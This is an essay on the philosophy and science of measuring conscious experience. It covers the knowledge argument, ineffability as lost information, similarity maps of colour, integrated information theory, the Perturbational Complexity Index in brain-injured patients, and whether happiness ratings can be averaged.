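The philosopher Frank Jackson described another famous case in a 1982 article, which Gertler's *The Knowledge Argument* (2005) calls the definitive statement of this line of thought. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black and white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. Jackson argued that if she already knew all the physical facts, what she learns must be a non-physical fact. He later retracted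 the argument (*The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Mary's case covers descriptions of every kind, since her books can contain words and diagrams as well as numbers. If something is still missing, more books won't supply it. The missing thing need not be non-physical. Nida-Rümelin and O Conaill (2019), in *Notes to Qualia*, mention the suggestion that the argument also works against some forms of dualism, the view that the mind is not physical. If some of Mary's books fully described a non-physical mind, she would presumably still learn something when she saw red, so the difficulty seems to come from learning by description, whatever the description is about.

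Most replies deny that Mary learns a new fact, according to Lumen Learning's *Qualia and Raw Feels*. The philosopher David Lewis held that she gains an ability, such as being able to imagine red and recognise it. Similarly, someone can know every fact about riding a bicycle and still be unable to ride one. Brian Loar held that Mary grasps an old fact in a new way. In the same way, a traveller who knows that the train leaves at noon may hear a clock strike twelve, realise that the train is leaving now and start running, without learning anything new about the timetable.

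Both replies defend physicalism, but under either one, Mary's books could be complete and she would still be unable to imagine red. A critic of metrics can therefore accept either reply and still say that scores do not convey feelings. The complaint is then less damaging, because it faults a description for not giving its reader an ability, much like faulting a map of a mountain for not teaching people to climb.

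Daniel Dennett replied more radically that experience has no indescribable qualities. Philosophers call the ways things seem to us "qualia", and *Quining Qualia* (Dennett, 1988) gives the example of how a glass of milk looks at sunset. People have thought of qualia as private, directly known and impossible to put into words. Dennett claims that experience has no properties that are special in any of these ways, and that anyone who appeals to such properties should first prove that they are not mistaken. As Love explains this view, the redness of red is nothing more than the states that lead us to react to red things and talk about them. A full account of those states would therefore leave nothing out, and Dennett thought that Mary, knowing everything, must in principle have had access to what red is like all along.

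Love answers that there is something more, the redness itself, and asks what first-person reports are evidence of if this conviction doesn't count as evidence. Dennett could say that they are evidence of what people believe about their experiences, and that those beliefs can be wrong. This position is consistent, but accepting it means giving up something that seems more certain than any argument against it.

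Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, take a position between the two. They agree with Dennett that experiencing pink requires judging that something is pink, but they think the experience also includes details that the judgement omits, such as how the colour stands out against green. They think the limited information in words can explain this omission, without supposing that experience is non-physical. They cite an estimate that the optic nerve carries about 10 million bits per second and calculate that an adult reading silently takes in about 190. The ratio is more than 50,000 to 1, although much of what the nerve carries may never become part of experience.

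### Ineffability as lost information

Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, develop this idea mathematically. They define the richness of experience as its entropy, which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which of the possible experiences someone is having. If *X* is the experience and *p*(*x*) is the probability of a particular one, its entropy in bits is

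*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

Ineffability, the property of an experience that it cannot be fully described, then comes in degrees. Ji and colleagues define it as conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the experience that remains once we have the report *Y*:

*H*(*X*|*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *I*(*X*;*Y*).

Here *I*(*X*;*Y*) is the information that the experience and the report share.

Suppose a person can be in any of 1,024 states, all equally likely. Each yes-or-no question can halve the possibilities, so it takes 10 questions to find the right one, and the entropy is 10 bits. Now suppose the person has 8 words, uses them equally often, and always uses the same word for the same state. Each word covers 128 states. A listener who hears the word needs 7 more questions to find the exact state, so 3 of the 10 bits have survived and 7 are lost. A larger vocabulary loses less:

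| Words available | States per word | Bits kept | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 3 | 7 |
| 64 | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| 512 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

Combining words also increases the number of possible descriptions. Four words in a row, chosen from the original eight, give 4,096 possible phrases. A rating from 0 to 10 has only 11 possible answers, so it can carry at most about 3.5 bits. These figures are upper limits, and someone who picked words at random would convey nothing about the experience, however many words they had.

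Ji and colleagues also explain why so much of what we can report comes in separate, nameable pieces. They treat the state of the brain at any moment as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. As the activity changes, the point moves like a ball rolling into a valley, until the activity settles into a stable pattern called an attractor. Many starting points lead to the same attractor, so a huge number of states fall into a few groups, each of which can be named with a word. For example, people looking at a Necker cube, a line drawing that can be seen in two orientations, see one orientation at a time and switch abruptly between them.

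Attractors can also arise through learning. In 2013, David Sussillo and Omri Barak trained an artificial neural network to remember whether the latest signal on each of three channels was +1 or −1. The trained network had an attractor for each of the eight possible combinations.

Sorting states in this way need not lose much that matters for a given task. Ji and colleagues describe a study of the auditory cortex of mice in which each local group of neurons jumped between at most three distinct patterns of response. Given only the pattern each group was in, a simple classifier identified the sound 86.2 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent when given the full record of activity.

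On their account, working memory, which briefly holds the few things we are attending to, settles into attractors, and people can describe only the attractor, not the path that led to it. Many paths lead to the same attractor, so information is lost before the person starts to speak, and a larger vocabulary cannot recover it. Suppose the 1,024 states settle into 64 attractors, with 16 states leading to each. Four bits are then lost. A vocabulary of 8 words loses three more bits and a vocabulary of 64 words loses no more, but even with 1,024 words the first four bits would still be missing.

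A well-timed question can sometimes recover details that a general description would miss. In experiments that George Sperling published in 1960, people briefly saw a grid of characters and were then asked about one row. They could generally name the characters in that row, usually about four, whichever row it was, but could not then name the rest. So the information about the other rows had been available for a moment. Researchers disagree about whether people consciously experience the characters they cannot report, and the model of Ji and colleagues is compatible with either answer.

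### Where the two accounts part

Conditional entropy measures how well a report singles out an experience, not how well it conveys one. In an example from Ji and colleagues, Bob almost always thinks of Beethoven when Alice talks about tennis. Bob's thoughts reliably indicate Alice's, so the conditional entropy is low, even though their thoughts have nothing in common.

To deal with such cases, they also use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. Ineffability is then the length of the shortest program that could reconstruct Alice's experience from her message, given what is already in Bob's brain. They prove that, on average, this length is no greater than the sum of three quantities:

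- the uncertainty that Alice's message leaves about her experience;
- the length of a program that would turn a description of how Bob's brain works into a description of how Alice's works;
- a constant.

If Alice describes red to Bob, who has been blind from birth, the program that turns one description into the other may be very long. Ji and colleagues explain Mary's case in the same way. She has memorised how brains respond to red, but this doesn't make her own brain respond that way. They consider their account closest to Lewis's view that she gains an ability.

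Suppose that each of 1,024 shades has its own number, and that Mary's colleagues outside the room always report the right number for what they see, so no bits are lost. Mary could keep a perfect record of which shades they saw and when, without any idea of what shade 613 looks like. Love's argument implies that no further symbols could tell her. Ji and colleagues would attribute her ignorance to the difference between her brain and the brains of the people outside the room, and they hold that experiences are "describable in principle", even to a listener who starts with no knowledge.

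That conclusion follows from their model, which represents an experience as a finite list of numbers that brain activity fully determines. Any finite list can be written out. Nagel and Love could accept all the mathematics and still deny that the list is the experience. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their model may not settle every question about how physical processes give rise to experience. Fernando and colleagues say that their account explains why people find consciousness puzzling but does not address the logic of the problem. *A neuroscientific hypothesis on the physical nature of consciousness* makes the related complaint that most theories that treat consciousness as information do not specify how information comes to be felt.

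The information account explains things that Love's argument doesn't, such as why some experiences are harder to put into words than others and why a larger vocabulary helps. It is also more relevant to judging a metric, because it describes a loss that a better metric can reduce. If two pains that differ in an important way get the same score, a finer scale or a second question may separate them. No change to the scale would let a Martian learn from the score what pain is like, but a nurse who has felt pain doesn't need to learn that from the score.

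Nagel did not think description was hopeless. The paper on bats ends by proposing an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experience to beings who could not have it. Nagel suggested starting with humans, by developing concepts to explain to someone blind from birth what seeing is like. Comparisons such as "red is like the sound of a trumpet" would help little, but the structure of perception might be easier to describe. Nagel still expected something to be left out.

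## Whether a map of relations keeps what a number loses

A single number can hold more than critics of metrics tend to assume. Suppose a patient rates the intensity and unpleasantness of a pain from 0 to 99, and a nurse interleaves the digits, so that an intensity of 37 and an unpleasantness of 82 become 3872. Anyone who knows the rule can recover both ratings, so nothing is lost. The same method works for ratings with endless decimals and for three or more ratings.

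But the packed number is a poor guide to how similar two pains are. An intensity of 49 and an unpleasantness of 50 give 4590. Raising the intensity by one point increases the packed number by 910, to 5500, while raising the unpleasantness by nine points increases it by only 9, to 4599.

If both ratings can vary continuously, any rule that gives every combination of ratings its own number must make such jumps. Suppose a rule never jumped. The combinations can be drawn as points in a square, and three of them can be labelled P, Q and R so that Q's number lies between the other two. Along a path from P to R that goes around Q, the number starts on one side of Q's number and ends on the other, so without a jump it must equal Q's number somewhere on the way. Two different pains would then share a number, so the rule would not give every combination its own.

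Packing an experience into a single number can keep all the information about it without preserving closeness, so two similar pains may get numbers that are far apart. The account of ineffability as lost information does not cover this problem, because no information is lost. Preserving closeness requires a symbol that can vary in as many directions as the experience can, such as a point on a map.

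### Experiences as points

A quality space represents each experience as a point, and the distance between two points represents how dissimilar the experiences are. Colour is the best-studied case. The wavelength of visible light is a single number, from about 400 nanometres at the blue end of the spectrum to 700 at the red end. *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness* explains that hues form a circle rather than a line, because purple looks similar to both blue and red and so joins the two ends. In the colour cone it describes, hue runs around the circle, brightness runs upwards, and saturation increases with distance from a grey centre.

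Some researchers go further and define an experience by its place in such a space. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* gives the example of the redness of red, which this approach would define by relations such as being more similar to orange than to blue.

A map of this kind still consists of numbers, one for each pair of experiences, so it has some of the problems that numbers have. The numbers count as distances only if they are the same in both directions, are zero only between identical points, and are never larger than the distance through a third point. Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?*, point out that the unit of distance is arbitrary, and they doubt that anything in experience corresponds to a real number with its endless decimals. In their view, exact distances are a useful tool, but only something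 coarser, such as degrees of felt similarity, could belong to the experience itself.

### What the Yoneda lemma requires

The neuroscientist Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues have built a research programme, called Qualia Structure, on maps of this kind. They ask people how similar two experiences are, which is much easier than describing either one. In *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026) think the method will be most useful for tastes and smells, where even the similarities are poorly understood. It isn't obvious, for example, whether most people would find a dry red wine more like a sweet red or a dry white.

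Tsuchiya and colleagues cite the Yoneda lemma to justify relying on comparisons. The lemma comes from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects through the maps between them. It implies that an object's relations to all the objects in its category determine it up to isomorphism, meaning that any two objects with the same relations have the same structure.

As a simple example, we can draw an arrow from one whole number to another whenever the first divides the second. The numbers with an arrow to 12 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. No other number has exactly this list, so the list identifies 12. But if we check only whether 2, 3 and 5 divide a number, we can't tell 12 from 6, 18 or 24.

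A finite set of similarity ratings resembles the shorter check. It leaves out most colours and every smell, sound and pain. The lemma also requires arrows that combine, so that an arrow from A to B and one from B to C give an arrow from A to C. Similarity ratings do not necessarily combine this way. Mathematicians can treat distances as a kind of arrow that does, because the direct distance between two points is never greater than the distance by way of a third, but people's ratings would have to obey that rule.

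Even with perfect distances, the lemma establishes little about experience. For distances, it implies that two points at the same distance from every point are the same point. Proving this doesn't require category theory, because the first point is at distance zero from itself, so the second must be at distance zero from it too. A complete map therefore identifies each place on it, but no theorem about maps can establish whether a place on the map is all there is to an experience.

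### Aligning colours without their names

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, tried the method on 93 colours. They recruited 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who reported being colour-blind, and checked those reports of colour-blindness with an online version of the Ishihara test, which uses patterns of coloured dots. Most of the colour-blind participants probably had trouble telling red from green. The colours made 4,371 possible pairs, counting each colour paired with itself, and nobody rated more than 162. This was too few for a personal map, so the researchers pooled the ratings of 128 people for each group map.

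Earlier studies usually compared such maps by assuming that one person's red corresponds to another's, which is the point in question. Kawakita and colleagues removed the colour labels and looked for the pairing that best preserved the distances. For example, suppose that on one map red and orange are 1 apart, orange and blue are 4 apart, and red and blue are 5 apart. On another map with unlabelled points, *q* and *r* are 1 apart, *p* and *r* are 4 apart, and *p* and *q* are 5 apart. The only pairing that preserves all three distances matches *q* with red, *r* with orange and *p* with blue.

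Real maps never fit perfectly, and 93 colours allow far too many pairings to try them all. The researchers used a method called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. If *D*ᵢⱼ is the distance between colours *i* and *j* on the first map, *D*′ₖₗ is the distance between *k* and *l* on the second, and *G*ᵢₖ is the weight given to pairing *i* with *k*, the basic aim is to make this sum as small as possible:

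Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² *G*ᵢₖ *G*ⱼₗ.

The sum grows when two colours that are close on one map are paired with two that are far apart on the other. A computer ran the search 200 times from different starting points and kept the pairing with the smallest mismatch. Only then did the researchers restore the labels to see how many colours had found their counterparts. They repeated the whole procedure for 20 random pairs of groups, with these average results:

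| Groups compared | Correct colour ranked first | Correct colour in top three | Correct colour in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The failure in the third row is informative because a simpler comparison had made the two kinds of map look alike. In one example, the distances on a typical map and a colour-blind map had a correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.88 between two typical maps. A correlation reduces thousands of differences to one number, and here it obscured the important fact that reddish and greenish colours were close together on the colour-blind map but far apart on the typical one. In simulations, some pairs of maps with correlations of about 0.7 aligned almost perfectly, while others aligned no better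 than chance.

However, these are maps of groups, and two random halves of a population tend to have similar averages even if the people in it differ widely. The colour-blind groups, for example, aligned well with one another although their members' colour blindness varied in severity. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that a reliable map of one person would take more than 4,000 ratings, and the University of Tokyo acknowledges in a press release that answering questions about individual differences requires maps of individuals. Hendren and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Yuki Togashi's team on aligning such maps.

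Children can do the task too, because it requires no verbal descriptions. In *Comparing color qualia structures through a similarity task in young children*, Moriguchi, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) had participants rate the similarity of pairs of colours on a four-level scale. According to Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025), the participants were Japanese children aged 3 to 12, Chinese children aged 6 to 8, and Japanese adults. The children's maps were already close to the adults', though judgements of some pairs changed with age. Such maps can add to verbal reports, since a three-year-old could hardly describe how orange looks.

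### Why a match is not enough

Two people with exactly the same colour experiences would find the same colours similar, so if their true maps differ, their experiences must differ too. Measured maps are less conclusive, because people may use the rating scale differently or rely on what they know about colours as well as on how the colours look. Kawakita and colleagues therefore treat each map as an approximation. Their result for colour-blind people is still convincing, because the maps differ just where we would expect from red–green colour blindness.

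A match is not sufficient, and a language model is the clearest example. When researchers had GPT-4 judge the similarity of the same colours, its map aligned well with that of people with typical vision, but the colour-blind group's map did not. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* reports that the colour-blind group's map matched GPT-4's for 1.08 per cent of colours and the typical group's for 7.53 per cent. On this test, a text-trained model resembles people with typical vision more than colour-blind people do. Kawakita and colleagues decline to conclude that such models see colours, and so does the philosopher Keith Allen, who objects in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* to the hypothesis that people whose experiences have the same structure must have the same experiences.

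Allen starts from an old thought experiment in which a tomato looks to one person the way grass looks to another. Maps can rule out some versions of this. If the space of colour experiences is asymmetrical, exchanging red and green experiences would change which colours seem alike, and the best alignment would pair one person's tomato with the other's grass. For people with typical vision, the alignments mostly paired colours with themselves or with close neighbours, which counts against a general exchange of this kind. But a creature with perfectly symmetrical colour vision could have its colours exchanged without changing its map. The philosopher David Chalmers has imagined aliens with more symmetrical colour vision than ours, according to *inverting qualia with group theory*.

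Adding relations narrows the possibilities further. Kawakita and colleagues suggest asking people to compare experiences across the senses, such as a musical tone with a colour. This larger map could break symmetries that a map of colours alone would leave. It would still not rule out a being whose experiences stand in the same relations but are completely unlike ours, or one that makes the same judgements and feels nothing.

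### A number for quantity and a structure for quality

Tononi's integrated information theory uses both a number and a structure. Its supporters identify how much experience a system has with a number called phi (Φ), and what the experience is like with the system's whole pattern of causes and effects. Hendren and colleagues, who include Tononi, want to describe the inner structure of a single experience without reference to other experiences, and they contrast this approach with the Qualia Structure programme.

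Integration means that the parts of a system together determine more about its past and future than they would if disconnected. Imagine two switches that exchange settings every second. If the first is on and the second is off, we know that in a second the first will be off and the second on. If random noise replaced the signals between them, we could no longer predict either setting. If each switch instead kept its own setting, disconnecting them would make no difference, so the pair would have no integrated information.

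The full calculation includes the causes and effects of many groups of parts, called distinctions, and the overlaps among those causes and effects, called relations. Phi is the sum of the integrated information in all of them, so it loses the pattern they form. Hendren and colleagues acknowledge that an experience of empty space could have the same phi as one full of different contents, and that the theory has no measure yet that distinguishes them.

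They suggest borrowing a measure of diversity that Tsuchiya and colleagues have applied to colours and emotion words. One version, called magnitude, estimates how many distinguishable points a map effectively has. For two points at distance *d*, it equals 2/(1 + *e*⁻ᵈ), which is 1 when the points coincide, about 1.46 at a distance of 1, and nearly 2 when they are far apart. This would give an experience a second number, but a pair of colours would score the same as a pair of smells the same distance apart.

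In the best-known objection to phi, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in 2014 that simple, regular networks of logic gates can have an arbitrarily high phi if they are big enough, even though they do nothing anyone would call intelligent. If phi measures consciousness, a large enough grid could be more conscious than a person. Aaronson took this as a refutation because he thought a theory of consciousness should at least get the obvious cases right.

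Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious, despite the intuition that it could not be. He asked readers to consider what it is like to stare at a blank wall. The experience contains an expanse of space in which every spot lies next to some spots and far from others, even though it seems simple. Tononi thinks that grid-like areas of the cortex produce this experience.

The blank wall shows that a plain experience can have a rich structure. It is much weaker evidence that grids can be conscious, because in people the grid-like areas belong to a brain that also remembers, acts and reports. We have no example of such an area working alone and producing a report of experience. This is the calibration problem again, so supporters can call the grid a surprising prediction and critics can call it a counterexample.

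### Newman's problem

Bertrand Russell argued that we know the structure of the physical world but not its intrinsic nature. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected that any collection of things can be given any structure, provided it has the right number of members. His objection is a problem for anyone who claims to know only the structure of something.

Three shades of grey, arranged from dark to light, form an order that we can write as a list of pairs: (dark, medium), (medium, light) and (dark, light). We can write a similar list for a toothache, the smell of coffee and the sound of a bell: (toothache, coffee), (coffee, bell) and (toothache, bell). In mathematics, each list is a relation, and these two have exactly the same structure. If someone claims only that some relation puts three experiences in order, the claim is true of any three experiences, and we learn from it only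 that there are three. In the same way, anyone could copy the distances from the map of 93 colours onto 93 smells.

The colour experiments avoid the problem because the researchers specify the relation they mean, which is the similarity that people report. The problem is harder for a theory meant to cover beings we cannot ask. Kleiner's *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science* uses integrated information theory as its main example. The theory's supporters can calculate a structure for any well-described system, but for a bat or a grid they cannot identify the felt relation that the structure describes. If they claim only that the experience has some relation with that structure, they have specified nothing about the experience except its number of elements.

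Kleiner's solution is to require that such claims also involve a felt relation corresponding to the mathematical one. The changes in experience that preserve the felt relation must be exactly those that preserve the mathematical relation. Requiring just any felt relation would be too weak, and so would requiring one that holds between the same number of things as the mathematical relation, since very different relations can both hold between two things.

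Kleiner and Ludwig illustrate the idea with three coloured chips. The left chip looks less similar to a reference chip than the right one does. If someone swaps the colours of the left and right chips, the left one no longer looks less similar. If someone instead recolours both chips but keeps the left one further from the reference than the right one, it still looks less similar. The felt relation changes if and only if the mathematical order changes.

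The three greys pass this test. Someone who sees dark beside medium, and then medium beside light, experiences the relation "darker than" both times, but not if the two shades swap places. The list from toothache to coffee to bell seems to fail, because no felt relation obviously holds between only those pairs in that direction.

Kleiner worries about structures with no symmetry. Kleiner determines which changes preserve a relation by considering rearrangements of the whole set, and the only rearrangement that preserves the order of the three greys leaves each where it is. Many different relations have this feature, so the test might not distinguish them. Kleiner replies that such relations cannot be the subject of a structural claim. This would be a serious drawback, because it would exclude the order of the three greys and any colour map with no symmetry.

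That concession seems unnecessary. The formal definitions in Kleiner's appendix apply to one pair at a time, and changing dark and medium grey to medium and light grey preserves "darker than" for that pair, although it does not rearrange the whole set. Kleiner's proof that relations without symmetry cannot qualify assumes that no change preserves the relation for any pair, which is false for the greys. Under the formal definitions, the felt relation must hold for exactly the pairs on the list, so two different lists cannot describe the same felt relation.

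Kleiner's condition requires a felt relation with the right pattern, which answers Newman's charge that structural claims are empty. But it doesn't specify which relation that is or how to find out, so the claims are less specific than one might hope. For many people, a toothache, the sound of a bell and the smell of coffee have a felt order, from least to most pleasant. A theory that predicted three ordered experiences in a bat would be correct whether they differed in pleasantness, loudness or brightness.

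Hendren and colleagues instead hold that each experience has an inner structure that explains its relations to other experiences, so the relations are not arbitrary. This helps on the physical side, because causes and effects are real relations that researchers can test by intervening in a system. It remains a conjecture about experience. Red does not seem to have parts when we look at it, and they say the inner structure they assign to colours is only a placeholder until someone discovers the real one.

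## Numbers checked against what people say they feel

Researchers can test some numbers against people's reports of whether they were conscious and how they felt. They can't check the phi of a grid of logic gates this way, because the grid can't report anything.

### The Perturbational Complexity Index

Doctors usually judge whether a brain-injured patient is conscious by behaviour, such as following a command. But a patient who does nothing may be unable to move, to perceive or to carry out the request, as *Thermodynamics of consciousness* points out, and people who are dreaming have experiences without responding to anyone. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013), in *A theoretically based index of consciousness independent of sensory processing and behavior*, introduced a measure that requires no behaviour, the Perturbational Complexity Index (PCI). Tononi is one of the authors, but PCI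 is not phi, and doctors can use it without accepting integrated information theory. It takes four steps:

1. A magnetic coil held against the head sends a brief pulse that makes neurons in one patch of the cortex fire. The researchers repeat the pulse many times.
2. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's response, which can last about 300 milliseconds. From these recordings, the researchers estimate which parts of the cortex were active at each moment.
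3. A statistical test separates the response from background activity. The result is a table of 1s and 0s with a row for each place and a column for each moment, and a 1 wherever the pulse had a significant effect.
4. A compression algorithm, of the kind that shrinks computer files, measures how much the table can shrink. The researchers rescale the result so that 0 means no significant response and 1 means maximal complexity.

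The row 0101010101010101 compresses well because "01, eight times" describes it completely, while the row 0110100010111001 has no such short description. The whole table compresses well if the pulse affects only one small area, because almost every entry is 0, or if the whole cortex responds in unison, because the rows repeat one another. PCI is high only when many areas respond in different ways.

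In the 2013 study, Casali and colleagues found values of 0.19 to 0.31 in patients who were clearly unconscious. Patients in a minimally conscious state, who show slight but definite signs of awareness, had values of 0.32 to 0.49. Two patients with locked-in syndrome, who are aware but almost completely paralysed, had values of 0.51 to 0.62. The ranges fall in the expected order, but the first two are only 0.01 apart.

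*Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016) set a cut-off using 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious, 102 of them healthy and 48 with brain injuries. Researchers tested some of the healthy participants during sleep or under anaesthetics and asked them afterwards what they had experienced. People given propofol or xenon typically recalled nothing and had low PCI. People given ketamine were just as unresponsive but often recalled vivid dreams, and their PCI was high. The index therefore matched what people reported rather than whether they responded.

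A cut-off of 0.31 classified every case correctly. The researchers chose it using these same cases, which tends to overstate accuracy, but no cut-off could have separated the two groups perfectly if their scores had overlapped. The test missed none of the 48 conscious patients, but with a sample that small, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

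The 2016 study then applied the cut-off to patients who could not communicate. The cut-off classified 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients as conscious. High values also appeared in 9 of 43 patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, who open their eyes but show no sign of awareness. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* repeated the test on 24 new patients, using each patient's highest value from several stimulation sites. Eleven of the 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of the 11 unresponsive ones scored above the cut-off.

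Across the two studies, 13 of 54 unresponsive patients had a brain response like that of a conscious person. These patients may have been conscious, or the index may have been wrong. The index gave no false positives in the benchmark group, but the unconscious people in that group had healthy brains and were asleep or anaesthetised. Its false-positive rate in injured brains is unknown, because unresponsive patients can't report whether they are conscious.

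Researchers are now trying the index soon after an injury, when the result could matter most. *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit* describes one critically ill patient who seemed unresponsive on other tests but whose response to the pulse suggested consciousness. In November 2024, Massachusetts General Hospital began *Measuring Brain Complexity to Detect and Predict Recovery of Consciousness*, a trial planned for 120 patients. According to the trial's summary, a patient's level of consciousness strongly influences whether families decide to withdraw life support. The researchers will compare the index with a combination of behaviour and brain responses during tasks, according to the trial's entry on MedPath. If a conscious patient cannot do the tasks, a correct high PCI would count as an error.

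A lower PCI does not necessarily mean less consciousness. Hagan, Buss and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alzheimer's disease with the TMS-EEG perturbation complexity index*, tested a newer variant of the index on people with early Alzheimer's disease. They were awake and able to talk, yet their values were significantly reduced, according to Neuroscience News' *Brain Stimulation Method Can Evaluate Consciousness in Alzheimer’s Disease*. The reports used to validate the cut-off were about whether someone was conscious, so they don't support reading 0.6 as twice as conscious as 0.3.

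PCI also gives no information about what an experience is like. Very different tables of 1s and 0s can compress by the same amount, so a person enjoying music and a person in agony could both score 0.5. The validation did not link particular values to particular experiences.

### Whether feelings come in amounts

Ratings of feelings concern what an experience is like, or at least how good or bad it is. People average these ratings and compare the differences between them, which makes sense only if feelings come in amounts.

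In 1882 the physiologist Johannes von Kries criticized Fechner's unit of sensation, arguing that we can't compare steps in sensation the way we compare the lengths of two rods. In his view, calling the step from faint to moderate pain equal to the step from moderate to severe is only a convention. He also thought it meaningless to say that one pain is ten times as strong as another.

The psychologist Joel Michell revived the objection about a century later. He holds that whether an attribute is a quantity is an empirical question, and that psychologists have mostly assumed that the answer is yes. If feelings have only an order, as the letters of the alphabet do, the steps between them have no size to measure.

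### How an average can reverse

The economists Bond and Lang showed how much depends on the steps in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). Their argument doesn't depend on Michell's claim, because it also works if happiness has a true scale that nobody knows.

Suppose three people in each of two groups rate their happiness:

| Group | Ratings | Average | Average if a 7 counts as 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
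| A | 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| B | 3, 4, 7 | 4.67 | 5.67 |

Counting a 7 as 10 keeps all six people in the same order but gives group B the higher average. If happiness can only be ranked, neither column is more correct than the other. The medians, 5 and 4, stay in the same order however we stretch the scale. The averages would also stay in order if group B's ratings were 3, 4 and 5, because each person in group A would then be at least as happy as the person of the same rank in group B.

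Bond and Lang argue that surveys can almost never establish such an advantage at every rank. Most happiness surveys offer only a few answers, and people who give the same answer may differ in how happy they are. In an example from a draft of the paper, Bond and Lang (2016) give two groups these answers:

| Answer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
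| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |

Group B looks happier. Researchers often assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group and that everyone switches answers at the same two levels of happiness, which we can call 0 and 1. Under these assumptions, group A has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.59, and group B has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.68. Because group B is more spread out, its members below about the 13th percentile are less happy than people at the same percentile in group A.

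A stretch that gives more weight to low levels of happiness can therefore put group A ahead. One such stretch replaces each level of happiness *x* with −exp(−*cx*), which keeps the levels in the same order. For a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the new average is −exp(−*cm* + *c*²*s*²/2). With *c* = 2, group A averages −0.74 and group B −0.76. Bond and Lang prove that some stretch will reverse the averages whenever the two spreads differ, and the spreads estimated from large surveys almost always do.

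*The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results* re-examines nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness. None holds without assumptions about how happiness is distributed.

But a possible stretch may be implausible. In the example, setting *c* to 2 makes the step from −1 to 0 count about seven times as much as the step from 0 to 1. Bond and Lang can fairly ask for a reason to rule this out, and a defender of averages needs evidence about how people use the scale.

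### What ratings predict

*The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) tested whether people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job and health predicted who would move house, separate, change jobs or go to hospital within the next year. People rated their satisfaction each year, mostly on scales from 1 to 7 or from 0 to 10. The data came from surveys that followed people for up to 34 years in Germany, 25 in the United Kingdom and 20 in Australia, with about 700,000 observations in all.

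They compared two statistical models for predicting changes such as a new job or a house move. One used a single satisfaction rating, and the other used economic and social facts such as income, education, marital status and number of children. Both also adjusted for age, survey year and each person's usual tendency to make that kind of change. The single rating predicted better in 9 of 12 comparisons, though often by little. For job changes in the United Kingdom, it explained 4.4 per cent of the variation, compared with 2.0 per cent for the economic and social facts. For house moves in Germany, the figures were 9.1 and 8.9 per cent.

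The chance of leaving also fell by roughly the same amount with each extra point of satisfaction, except for separations in the United Kingdom. In Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships*, people who rated their job 6 out of 7 had a 10 per cent chance of quitting. Kaiser and Oswald conclude that people somehow use a reliable numerical scale for their feelings, even though no such scale exists outside their minds.

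The predictions are good evidence that people don't choose the numbers at random, but weaker evidence that the steps between them are equal. Suppose ratings of 1, 2 and 3 stood for satisfaction of 1, 4 and 9, and the chance of quitting fell in proportion to the square root of satisfaction. The graph of ratings against quitting would still be a straight line. Two curves cancelling like this in several areas of life and three countries would be a coincidence, unless people use ratings and make decisions in similarly uneven ways. Bond and Lang also note that school test scores predict later earnings, although nobody disputes that the scores only rank pupils.

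### How much stretching is realistic

In a June 2026 version of Kaiser and Lepinteur's *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025), 1,127 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. They then moved sliders along a line to show how far apart the numbers had seemed when they answered. The sliders started at random positions to avoid suggesting even spacing.

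Kaiser and Lepinteur measure how unevenly each person spaces the points on a scale with *C*, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by its largest possible value. *C* is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap contains the entire difference between the ends of the scale. Among people who passed the checks on attention and understanding, the average *C* was 0.17 after corrections for careless answers. Over a third of them said they had meant the gaps to be equal, and very few had a *C* above 0.5.

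Kaiser and Lepinteur call a score of 0.17 only mildly uneven. But sliders left at their random positions would average about 0.3, so 0.17 is slightly closer to random than to equal. A different test, which is easier to trust, found a similar average unevenness of about 0.14. People rated how tall they were from 0 to 10 and then gave their height, which showed how many centimetres each step covered.

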